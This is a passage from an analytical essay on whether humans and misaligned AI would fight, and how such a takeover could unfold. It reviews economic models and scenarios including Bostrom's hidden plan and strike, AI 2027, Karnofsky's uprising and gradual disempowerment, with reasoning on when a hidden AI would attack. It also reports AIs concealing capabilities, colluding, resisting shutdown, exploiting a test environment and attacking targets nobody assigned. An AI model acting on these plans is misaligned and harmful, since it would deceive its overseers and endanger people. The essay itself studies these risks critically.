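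Humans with no leverage of either kind would have to rely on the AI's alignment. Mohseni shows that a fully independent AI would need an α of at least κx/(κx + b), where κ is its output per unit of resources, x is the share humans need, and b is their welfare before AI, about 0.63. With x at 0.1, the minimum is 0.61 if κ is 10 and 0.99 if κ is 1,000. Mohseni notes that these values depend on the units chosen for the two sides' payoffs, so the rise matters more than the exact numbers. The minimum would level off if the AI's goal could be satisfied, so that more resources no longer advanced it, or if resources became more productive in human hands as fast as the AI became more capable.

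Alignment might not last even if developers achieved it. If aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to humans, selfish AIs that leave nothing have more to invest and will spread faster unless someone stops them. If monitors catch one selfish AI in five and confiscate 40 per cent of its resources, the expected penalty is 8 per cent. That is less than the 10 per cent a selfish AI keeps by giving humans nothing, so selfish AIs still take over.

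### Would human work be worth its cost?

Thompson's results and Mohseni's both depend on whether the AI needs people. Thompson's punishments could restrain an AI that needed nothing from humans, because they work the same way as Mohseni's γ. But Thompson's other cases require humans to produce something the AI can't get more easily without them. Otherwise, people who moved to a rival would take nothing valuable with them, and machines would replace people who stopped mining.

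Competition between AIs doesn't change this. Mohseni finds that if several AIs bid for human help, they will raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, which is 0.05 when θ is 0.95.

Thompson thinks humans would stay useful because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might be a better miner than any human but have more valuable things to do, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to people.

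Yudkowsky rejects this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a September 2024 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He gives an example in which one country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while its neighbour needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, the first must work 26 hours and the second 50 without trade. If the first makes extra buns and trades some for hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours, so both countries gain even though the first is faster at making both foods.

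But the calculation only compares trading with working alone. It leaves out the possibility that the first country could take its neighbour's land and use it better. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could often gain more from Native Americans' land than from trade with them, and that despite comparative advantage, people sent horses to the glue factory once they had cars. A horse may still be able to do useful work, but the work is worth less than its hay costs.

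Thompson's model also leaves out the option of replacing humans with machines. In the model, patience protects people from being robbed, but with this option added, it also gives the AI a reason to get rid of them. Suppose the AI gets 6 a year by taxing human miners, but could spend 20 on machines that would get 7 a year from the same land. The extra 1 a year is worth 10 in total to an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, so it keeps the humans. It is worth 100 to a more patient AI with a discount factor of 0.99, so that AI replaces them.

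An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, argues that very unequal species can still benefit each other, as humans and bees do. Bees fit Mohseni's condition well because they pollinate crops that would be expensive to pollinate by hand. Mohseni's counterexample is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do the essential work of its mitochondria, and then lost them.

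Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent of humans, but new tasks for people might keep appearing. Even then, trade might protect only some people. If the AI could buy what it needed from any of several groups, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, could do well while everyone else became poorer.

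Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them through pollution. He suggests humans could pay it to stop, and would try harder to arrange this if the damage were worse. But it isn't clear what they could pay with, since an AI that could make everything it wanted would have little use for their money or labour.

### Would a self-sufficient AI leave humans alone?

Barnett argues that as people became less important to the economy, AIs could eliminate them more easily but would also have less reason to harm them, because people would interfere less with the AIs' plans. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to fight them.

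Barnett also considers whether humans would be like the wild animals that people kill when they clear forests. He expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might be able to enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, since each could one day be weaker than its successors. Byrnes doubts that such a norm would hold. He thinks that most people follow norms because they care a great deal about how others see them, and that AIs without this motive would obey only the rules that someone could enforce.

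The history of hunter-gatherers doesn't support Barnett's optimism. Aboriginal Tasmanians were no threat to the British Empire, but in the 1820s colonists wanted their hunting grounds for sheep. The Tasmanians fought back and killed more than 200 colonists, and historians call the conflict the Black War. Few Tasmanians survived it. Barnett's argument shows that others have little reason to attack a weak group as an obstacle, but they may still want something the group owns.

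Yudkowsky's essay focuses on this second motive. He wrote it before Barnett's post, in answer to people who want faster AI development and argue that the solar system is too big for a superintelligence to bother with Earth. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his wealth would be $77. Being rich doesn't mean he would give you $77, because he would also have to want to. Similarly, an AI that didn't care about humans would have no reason to give up even a tiny part of its energy for them.

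Yudkowsky admits this assumes an AI that always wants more. He thinks developers will build such AIs because they are more useful. If one of OpenAI's models escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. His example of a persistent AI is OpenAI's o1. In a 2024 hacking test, the software o1 was supposed to attack failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the software, and had that copy reveal the answer. He adds that a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work.

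Yudkowsky's argument is a convincing reply to people who rely on the size of the solar system alone. It is weaker if the AI cares about humans even slightly, because a small motive is enough for a small sacrifice. If humans needed only Earth's share of the Sun's light to be as well off as before, the minimum alignment in Mohseni's formula would be less than one in a million, even with κ at 1,000. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs only about 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could spare the resources to keep people alive if it wanted to, but he doesn't think developers know how to make an AI want this. Mohseni adds that people would be harder to satisfy if they also wanted the power to correct the AI, since an AI pursuing its own goal has a reason to resist correction.

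The AI would also have to get into space before it could use all of that energy. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that AIs would have no reason to compete with us for Earth, because they do best in a cold vacuum, have no use for water and so would prefer space. That may be true of an AI that already has factories in orbit, but a new superintelligence would have to begin with the mines and power stations on Earth. People use a far larger share of the energy available on Earth than of the Sun's whole output, so the AI might be most likely to take resources from humans in its first years, even if it planned to leave Earth alone later.

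### Would it remove humans to prevent a rival?

An AI that wanted nothing people owned might still be threatened by what they could build. Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it. The first AI could try to watch everyone and stop every such project, but some people would try to evade its surveillance. He thinks killing people would be much easier than monitoring them.

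Barnett's comparison with hunter-gatherers has a problem, because hunter-gatherers can't build anything that would threaten a modern state, while a fairly small group of people with enough chips might be able to build a dangerous AI, even if humans no longer mattered to the economy. The existing AI would have more reason to fear these people than their numbers or wealth alone would give it.

An AI wouldn't necessarily have to kill everyone, though. Training an advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. An AI could seize or destroy those factories and the largest data centres, then watch for attempts to rebuild them. This would take far less surveillance than watching eight billion people. One commenter on Soares's post thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance closer to 50 per cent than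 99.

The AI's motive to stop humans from building a rival would probably be strongest early on. A rival that started a month after the first AI might catch up, while one that started ten years later might have no chance. So human inventors would threaten the AI most while it was still fairly weak and people could still fight back.

The same difficulty affects Mohseni's advice that humans should preserve their ability to inflict losses on AI. If humans could destroy a fifth of an AI's output, it would have a reason to offer them a good deal, but also a reason to disarm them, and it might do so if it thought a surprise attack would work. Weapons that could survive such an attack would be much safer leverage than weapons that could not.

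### Which of these outcomes would be wars?

An attack is most likely if the AI cares nothing for humans, can win without losing much, and either wants what they have or fears what they might build. Such an attack would pass the tests of purpose and large-scale violence. But if humans could hardly damage the AI, the attack would fail the test that each side can hurt the other and would be closer to a massacre. If humans could do serious damage, the AI would have a reason to make a deal instead. An attack is therefore most likely to become a war if humans can hurt the AI but something prevents a deal, such as a mistake about who would win or the AI's fear of a rival.

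If the AI had no more efficient way to get what people produce, and was patient enough to want it year after year, it would probably demand tribute. People would hand over part of their output because they had no good alternative. This would be conquest in a sense, but it wouldn't be a war, because there would be no large-scale violence and the two sides wouldn't be responding to each other's moves. A revolt might turn it into one, as Manco Inca's rebellion against the Spanish did.

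An AI would probably ignore people if it didn't want their work or resources and didn't fear their inventions. If its pollution killed people, their deaths would be a side effect, like the starvation in the solar-panel example. A war could follow only if people fought back.

Humans and a far stronger AI could also coexist under a better arrangement than tribute, because it cared about them, because it needed them and couldn't dictate terms, or because they could hurt it. If it cared about them, there would be no conflict to settle by force. If only the threat of damage held it back, the result would be more like the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, which people called a cold war because the two sides avoided fighting each other openly. Such a standoff would fail the test of large-scale violence as long as the threat worked. Each superpower kept building weapons to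 maintain its threat, and humans would likewise have to increase the damage they could do as fast as the AI's output grew.

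## What do writers on existential risk think a takeover would involve?

An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers who count AI among these risks mostly describe four kinds of takeover. An AI might prepare in secret and then strike once, or huge numbers of AIs might rise up together. People might also lose control gradually without anyone attacking them, or they might fight each other over AI.

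All of these scenarios are about future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AIs can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

### A hidden plan and a single strike

The best-known version is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and has four phases:

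1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own design, although at first it needs a lot of human help.
2. The AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AIs. Each improvement helps it find the next one, so its abilities rise very fast.
3. It makes a long-term plan and prepares in secret. It hides how capable it has become, pretends to be docile, and gathers money, computers and human helpers.
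4. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. It may begin with a strike that kills everyone and destroys any machines that could oppose it.

Bostrom tells readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human. He adds that an AI that was certain people couldn't interfere might skip the strike and start building, and everyone might die as it covered the planet with factories and solar panels. The strike therefore makes most sense for an AI that thinks people could still cause it some trouble.

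During the hidden phase, the AI tries to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A government or a company could have one too. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book, one reader suggests that the United States may have had such a lead in 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. Another doubts it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to a few atomic bombs by overrunning the rest of Europe. According to another comment, a country with an even chance of ruling the world and an even chance of destruction would probably not take the gamble, but an AI that didn't mind risk might.

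It is hard to say how a small project could get so far ahead. One estimate in the same discussion is that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. Ten thousand times $1 billion is $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2014. Another commenter thought a smaller share would be enough if the team used it to control the right things, such as armies, or stole what it needed. Christiano answered that theft would work only if the AI was better at it than the rest of the world, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. He thought a sudden lead was most plausible if a tiny part of the economy, such as AI research,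 quickly became the most valuable part.

The American computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence would bring a large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, quotes his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Bostrom partly avoids the problem by definition, since he says an AI has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategy only if it far exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with several superpowers would certainly be dangerous, but Davis questioned whether intelligence alone would provide them.

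### Why would the AI stay hidden?

An attack that people notice gives them a chance to respond, for instance by switching off the AI's computers. An AI that can plan well should therefore avoid such an attack if waiting would make it more likely to succeed.

Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks today. A year of secret preparation would raise this to 95 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent risk that people would discover the plan and shut the AI down. Waiting gives it about an 86 per cent chance overall (0.9 × 0.95), so it waits. If it is still undiscovered a year later, it should attack, because waiting another year would carry the same risk and give it at most a 90 per cent chance. By then people have only a 5 per cent chance of stopping it. A patient AI would therefore attack at about the time when people were least able to fight back.

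Whether the AI would do better to wait depends on how likely people are to discover its plan. If the risk of discovery were 50 per cent a year, waiting would give the AI only about a 48 per cent chance of success, and it would do better to attack at once. People would then have a 40 per cent chance of defeating it. Better monitoring might therefore lead the AI to attack sooner, but while people could still resist.

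*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes a long wait of this kind. Its dates are not a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI when it published *AI 2027*, but is not its median forecast.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AIs to design better AIs. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of ordinary progress every week. Agent-4 has different goals from the company and secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

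People do find signs of this. An older AI notices that Agent-4 may be sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the researchers' warning to the *New York Times*. But the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The AI fails to keep its plan completely secret, but the plan survives because people decide that stopping would put them at too great a disadvantage.

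The story has two endings, and in the one that follows this vote, Agent-5 considers a coup in December 2027 but decides against it because humans could probably still "pull the plug". It makes itself indispensable to officials and persuades the American military to let it build weapons and robots by arguing that China is doing the same. The leading Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a single new AI replaces them both. The new AI serves the two that designed it, though people think it will serve both countries. In mid-2030 it finds that people are in the way of its factories, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

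AI 2027 describes a scenario in which December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control. By 2029 everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight, but people grow more trusting every week because nothing bad has happened. The AIs start killing people about two and a half years after that December, so the takeover is largely over before any violence begins.

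Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also tells a story of secret preparation, but its AI doesn't need to start far above human level. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's claim that even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us. Humans take about 20 years to reach adulthood, while new copies of the AI would be ready almost at once, share its goal and work without rest.

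Sable, the AI in the book, escapes from the company that made it. It later spreads a disease that causes cancer, and people give AIs more and more computing power in the hope of finding treatments. Sable doesn't kill everyone immediately because it still needs human workers, whom robots gradually replace. This takes longer than Bostrom's strike, and people spend much of that time fighting the disease without knowing that Sable caused it.

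Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without a body could pay people to act for it. Their example is Truth Terminal, an AI with an account on the social network X. It asked for funds to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that people will give money to an AI, but weaker evidence that an AI could run its own affairs, because a human, Andy Ayrey, created the account and looked after it.

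These stories pass the tests of purpose and large-scale violence, but people don't know they have an enemy until it is too late to respond, and the AI waits until they can no longer do it much harm. If its plan works, the result is closer to the massacre in the earlier table than to the war between two states. If people discover the plan early and the AI has to fight them, the conflict could pass all five tests.

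### An uprising by many AIs

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs might not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them if there were enough AIs. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky imagined an AI that could do roughly anything a person can do by working remotely on a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just finished training could use the same computing power to run a great many copies. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, and assumed that this AI would arrive in about 2036. Training would take 10³⁰ calculations, and each copy would need 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Then:

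10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year (Karnofsky wrote "several hundred million"). That would be over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He expected the number to grow as the AIs earned money to rent more computers and found ways to run more copies on each one.

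The estimate depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running a copy. If training took a thousandth as much computing power as assumed, the company could run about 300,000 copies for a year. If running each copy took ten times as much as assumed, it could run about 30 million. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but he noted that using all her central estimates would have given a larger population at a later date.

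Karnofsky's estimate is now four years old. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms, about one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. But the figures measure different things. Karnofsky estimated how many human-level workers a company could run if it used all its training hardware, while Anthropic counted the agents on a single platform, each of which may do much less than a human worker. Large groups of AIs already work inside companies, but we can't tell from this comparison whether Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 was too high.

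Karnofsky expects people would create most of this population themselves, because the AIs would be profitable. The AIs would take on more jobs, perhaps including operating robots and military drones, and would mostly behave well. A few might steal or lie, but people would keep using AI. Once the AIs had a good chance of winning, they would act together.

He compares this to a civil war or revolution. Rebels usually avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and a population can go from peace to fighting quickly once people see that others will join them. In East Germany, the Berlin Wall opened only a month after around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. That revolution was almost bloodless because the people with guns didn't use them. If AIs operated most of a country's weapons and refused to fire on other AIs, an uprising might also end without much fighting.

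Human rebels have to find out who else is willing to rebel, and they risk arrest if they ask the wrong person. Copies of one AI might find this easier, since each could guess from its own reasoning what the others would do. They might still disagree, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

Karnofsky thinks the AIs would also need at least one "AI headquarters", a site with computers and factories that they could defend. Without one, people who realised what was happening could shut down or attack the places where most of the servers were. Human allies might own the site on the AIs' behalf, or a government might agree to protect it. He suggests that people might hesitate to attack it once it was strong enough, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Even once everyone knew that the AIs there wanted independence, they might not see the full extent of the threat.

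A defended site would give people a definite target and the AIs something valuable to lose. This would make the conflict more like an ordinary war, and make threats and negotiation more useful. The AIs could reduce this vulnerability by spreading themselves across many sites, including some that people thought they still controlled.

Many people expect competition between companies and governments to prevent an uprising, because each would have its own AIs. Karnofsky answers that the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That is right if the AIs cooperate with one another against people, but he assumes this without arguing for it. If half of the AIs sided with humans, their large numbers would help both sides.

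Of the scenarios in which AIs attack people, this one comes closest to passing all five tests. Both sides would have aims, and each would know about the other once the uprising began. People could destroy data centres, and the AIs could respond. But if the AIs had already secretly gained control of most weapons, people might be unable to fight back, in which case the uprising would be another version of the single strike.

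### Losing control without an attack

In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a takeover with no decisive attack. He starts from the claim that AI training works best when we can measure success. For example, we can measure reported crimes more easily than people's safety. If a police force rewarded an AI for lowering crime figures, the AI might find ways to discourage people from reporting crimes.

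At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as AIs became more capable, they would find less obvious ways to improve the figures, and people would rely on other AIs to check them. Companies, governments and individuals would keep pursuing goals that were easy to measure. Deliberate human choices would have less and less effect on what happened, and there might be no particular day on which people lost control.

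In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument that humans could lose control in small steps, without any attack, as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. They argue that institutions serve human interests partly because they need humans. A government needs people to pay taxes and serve in its army, and a company needs workers. If AIs did most of this work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and strikes and protests would have less effect.

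The changes could also reinforce each other. If AIs ran a company successfully, it could spend more on lobbying and obtain laws that let AIs run more companies. The AIs would not have to plot against anyone, since each might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

Countries with a lot of oil provide some evidence for this. Many political scientists think governments that rely on oil money tend to be less democratic, because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI has a similar effect, countries with strong institutions may be able to resist it for a long time.

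People would still be alive, so they could also notice what was happening and reverse it. Voters could elect a government that limited the use of AI, or customers could choose companies run by humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are generally pessimistic about AI, point out that governments dealt effectively with the damage to the ozone layer. In that case, though, companies had found substitutes for the chemicals responsible, so people didn't have to give up refrigerators.

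Giving up AI could be much more damaging. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, governments agree to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months. The economy is in disarray and some people fear it will collapse, even though only 13 per cent of AI computing power had been serving outside users and most of the rest had been doing research. A society that used most of its AIs to run hospitals, farms and power stations would suffer much more. A country that stopped alone would also fall behind its rivals.

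People would also have to notice the problem, which would be difficult in Christiano's scenario because officials would be relying on AIs for the statistics that might reveal it. I think the objection is strong early on, when people can still do most jobs and check most of the figures, but it weakens the longer they wait.

If the AIs resisted an attempt to reverse course, the dispute could become violent. The second half of Christiano's post describes a more sudden failure, in which some AIs have learned to seek influence and behave well only while this helps them. A war or natural disaster disrupts the systems that keep them in check. A few AIs stop following instructions, and the disruption makes others do the same. People can't regain control, and the result would look like an uprising even if no AI had organised one.

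Without such a failure, this family resembles a war the least. There is no large-scale violence, and the AIs may have no shared purpose. People know that the AIs exist, but may not think of them as opponents. People could switch the AIs off, although doing so would hurt them more as they came to depend on the AIs.

### War among humans

People might also fight each other over whether to build a superintelligence. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains, predicted this in *The Artilect War* (2005). He expects "Cosmists", who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects far beyond ours), to fight "Terrans", who fear that artilects would wipe out humanity. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would try to become artilects by altering their own brains. De Garis thinks that Cosmists and Terrans could never compromise and that their war, late this century, would kill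 billions. He presents arguments for both sides and concludes that he is a Cosmist.

He bases the death toll on the growth in deaths from major wars over the past two centuries. But no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, so the trend had stopped decades before he wrote. His claim that compromise is impossible is also doubtful. People who disagreed about whether to build artilects might still agree to delay them or limit their powers, particularly if the alternative was a war that killed billions.

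De Garis's war could take place before any artilect existed. It would pass all five tests, but both sides would be human.

Rival countries might fight for a different reason. *AI 2027* concludes that an international race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", because the leading country will gain a decisive military advantage unless someone stops it. In the story, the White House asks for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and some Chinese officials want to move against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips American AI companies use. The same problem of shifting power might lead humans to attack a growing AI.

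An AI might also deliberately provoke a war between humans. The 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project begins with a change to *AI 2027*. In the more hopeful ending of the original, people shut down Agent-4 and it doesn't resist. Kokotajlo admits in a commentary that this was a flaw, because Agent-4 would probably have found some way to resist.

In the new version, Agent-4 expects people to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then allies with China's leading AI, and later arranges for copies of itself to appear all over the internet. It tells dozens of governments that the United States shut it down because it wouldn't serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, partly because they fear falling behind, and it gains influence over their weapons.

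The two AIs think they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight each other. But an American AI called Elara-3 is improving faster than they are, so they don't expect a better chance later and decide to escalate the crisis. In December 2027 Iranian drones attack an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States continues its AI research.

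The United States destroys much of Iran's drone industry but doesn't escalate further. The two AIs then offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 would use the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. It accepts because it wants to avoid deaths in a war and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything.

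Kokotajlo finds this sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, and says there might have been a third world war instead. He takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the war games his group runs. Such games can show which moves players find plausible, but not how likely a war would be.

If the crisis had become a world war, the fighting between countries would have passed every test. But the conflict between humans and the AIs would have failed the test of mutual awareness, at least at first, because most people wouldn't have known that AIs had encouraged the war and hoped to benefit from it.

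### What separates the scenarios?

| Test | Hidden plan and single strike | Uprising by many AIs | Loss of control without an attack | War among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful parties | Yes | Yes | Humans, but perhaps no shared aim among the AIs | Yes |
| Mutual awareness | Only the AI, until it strikes | Yes, once the uprising begins | Neither side need see an opponent | Yes between the human sides, though an AI's role may be secret |
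| Large-scale violence | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Sustained exchange of moves | No | Yes, if people still control enough weapons | No | Yes |
| Each side can hurt the other | Hardly, by the time of the strike | Yes, at least at first | Yes, but switching off the AIs also hurts people | Yes |

The speed of improvement matters most for Bostrom's scenario. At the pace *AI 2027* describes, a year's progress every week, a one-month lead equals more than four years of ordinary progress. If AIs improve slowly, rivals can keep up, and people are likely to see weaker AIs try to seize power and fail. Karnofsky's uprising doesn't require AIs to improve beyond human level, and gradual disempowerment could take decades.

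A large population of AIs could replace human workers and soldiers, so it wouldn't need extraordinary inventions to win. But many AIs would find it harder to keep a secret, especially if different companies had trained them to have different goals. A single AI, or many copies with the same goals, could more easily prepare a surprise attack.

The scenarios also differ in how much people already use AI. Bostrom's AI could begin in a single laboratory, whereas gradual disempowerment requires AIs throughout the economy. Karnofsky thinks it could be more dangerous in some respects if cautious governments allowed only a few human-level AIs, because one that escaped could make many copies of itself and would have little competition for the world's spare computers. Using AI widely would reduce that danger, but make people more dependent on AIs and give the AIs more control over machines.

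Cooperation between AIs may make the biggest difference to how a conflict ends. In both scenarios from Kokotajlo's group, the misaligned American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other. In *AI 2027*, no powerful AI is on the human side, and nearly everyone dies. In the later story, an AI called Elara-3 tells the White House about the offer, and humanity survives with a quarter of the universe. The story's author says Elara-3 turns out well partly because he is more optimistic than his colleagues about making AIs share human goals.

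## How much of a fight could humans put up?

If an AI attacked people, how much they could fight back would depend on how quickly it could turn intelligence into power, meaning control over machines, money, weapons and people. If a new superintelligence could design and build decisive weapons within a week of escaping, people would have no time to organise, so there would be hardly any struggle. If it needed ten years to get factories, robots and its own electricity supply, people would probably notice, and it would have to survive a long period in which they could hurt it, though it might still win.

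### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the conversion to be quick. Kraus sets out their reasons for thinking laboratory work wouldn't slow a superintelligence much. It could simulate many experiments instead of running them, and learn more from existing measurements. Where it was still unsure, it could build in a wide margin for error, as engineers do with bridges. It could also use its first few experiments to build faster laboratories. Outside the laboratory, it could set thousands of copies of itself to work on different parts of a plan and hire people for physical work.

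Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time, but not that they would make it easy to invent the microscopic self-copying factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Cells in a dish take days to grow, however intelligent the experimenter is.

How much faster thinking helps depends on how much of a project is spent waiting. Suppose a new technology would take human scientists 100 weeks, with 60 for thinking and 40 for waiting on experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would cut the 60 weeks to about ten hours, but the project would still take 40 weeks, so it would be only two and a half times as fast. If simulations let the AI skip four experiments in five, the wait would fall to 8 weeks and the project would be about 12 times as fast. (Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.) The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how many experiments thinking can replace.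 Engineers can already simulate an aircraft wing well. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, even after years of modelling and animal tests, so there is a lot in biology that people can't yet predict.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after something is invented, people still have to turn it into products and reorganise their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because most of the gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will give an AI important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important jobs, so people will probably catch a badly misaligned one early.

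This argument works less well for a knowingly hostile AI. A company may take years to adopt a new tool, but an AI that breaks into the company's network doesn't need to wait. It could also behave well in less important jobs until someone gave it a more important one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think researchers can learn to detect it. That may be true of today's models, but it is harder to count on with a superintelligence. Their argument is stronger for things an AI would need in bulk, such as robots and power stations, because these come out of the ordinary economy and people would see them being built.

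### What would an AI still need from people?

A superintelligence's data centres would need chips, electricity, cooling and spare parts. People mostly supply these today, and replacing those people with robots would take many steps.

Long plans are fragile. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only about 36 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent if each step works 99 per cent of the time. A superintelligence would presumably have better odds at each step than we would, and it could often try again. With one retry for each step, the plan with 95 per cent steps would work 95 per cent of the time. But a failed break-in or an odd order for laboratory equipment can alert people, so a retry may be riskier than the first attempt. Greater intelligence also can't remove all of the uncertainty, since some of it comes from things like how a frightened official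 will react.

An online essay, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, describes another possible delay. An AI that wants a cleverer successor may not know how to make it share its goals, which is the same problem its own developers have. In the essay's story, an AI called LLM-X decides that building a successor is too risky and flees, and some commentators say humans are at war with it. An AI that stayed at human level would be far easier to fight than one that kept improving, though it could still copy itself, because a copy would have the same goals.

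### How good are today's AIs at hacking and persuasion?

In takeover stories, the AI usually breaks into computers and persuades people to help it, and researchers have measured both abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 in May. The improvement could partly be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more of them nearly one time in five.

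Finishing all 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts implies an average success rate of about 98 per cent per step. A plan that needed five such break-ins in a row, with no second chances, would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time.

In September 2026 the institute reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

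These tests differ greatly from a conflict with a world that defends itself. The 32-step network had no staff watching for an intruder, and the AI was not penalized for setting off alarms. Real defenders can disconnect machines and change passwords, and an AI attempting a takeover would have to keep control of what it captured for months or years. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were attacking a real company.

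In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Donating is at most a mild case of this, so the result counts somewhat against their prediction. But someone deciding whether to donate has little reason to suspect a trap, whereas an officer asked by an AI to hand over control of some missiles would have colleagues to consult and orders to check.

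The AI could look for the people easiest to persuade. If it asked a million people for help and one in 10,000 agreed, it would have 100 helpers, but any of the 999,900 people who refused might report it.

### Would a slight advantage be enough?

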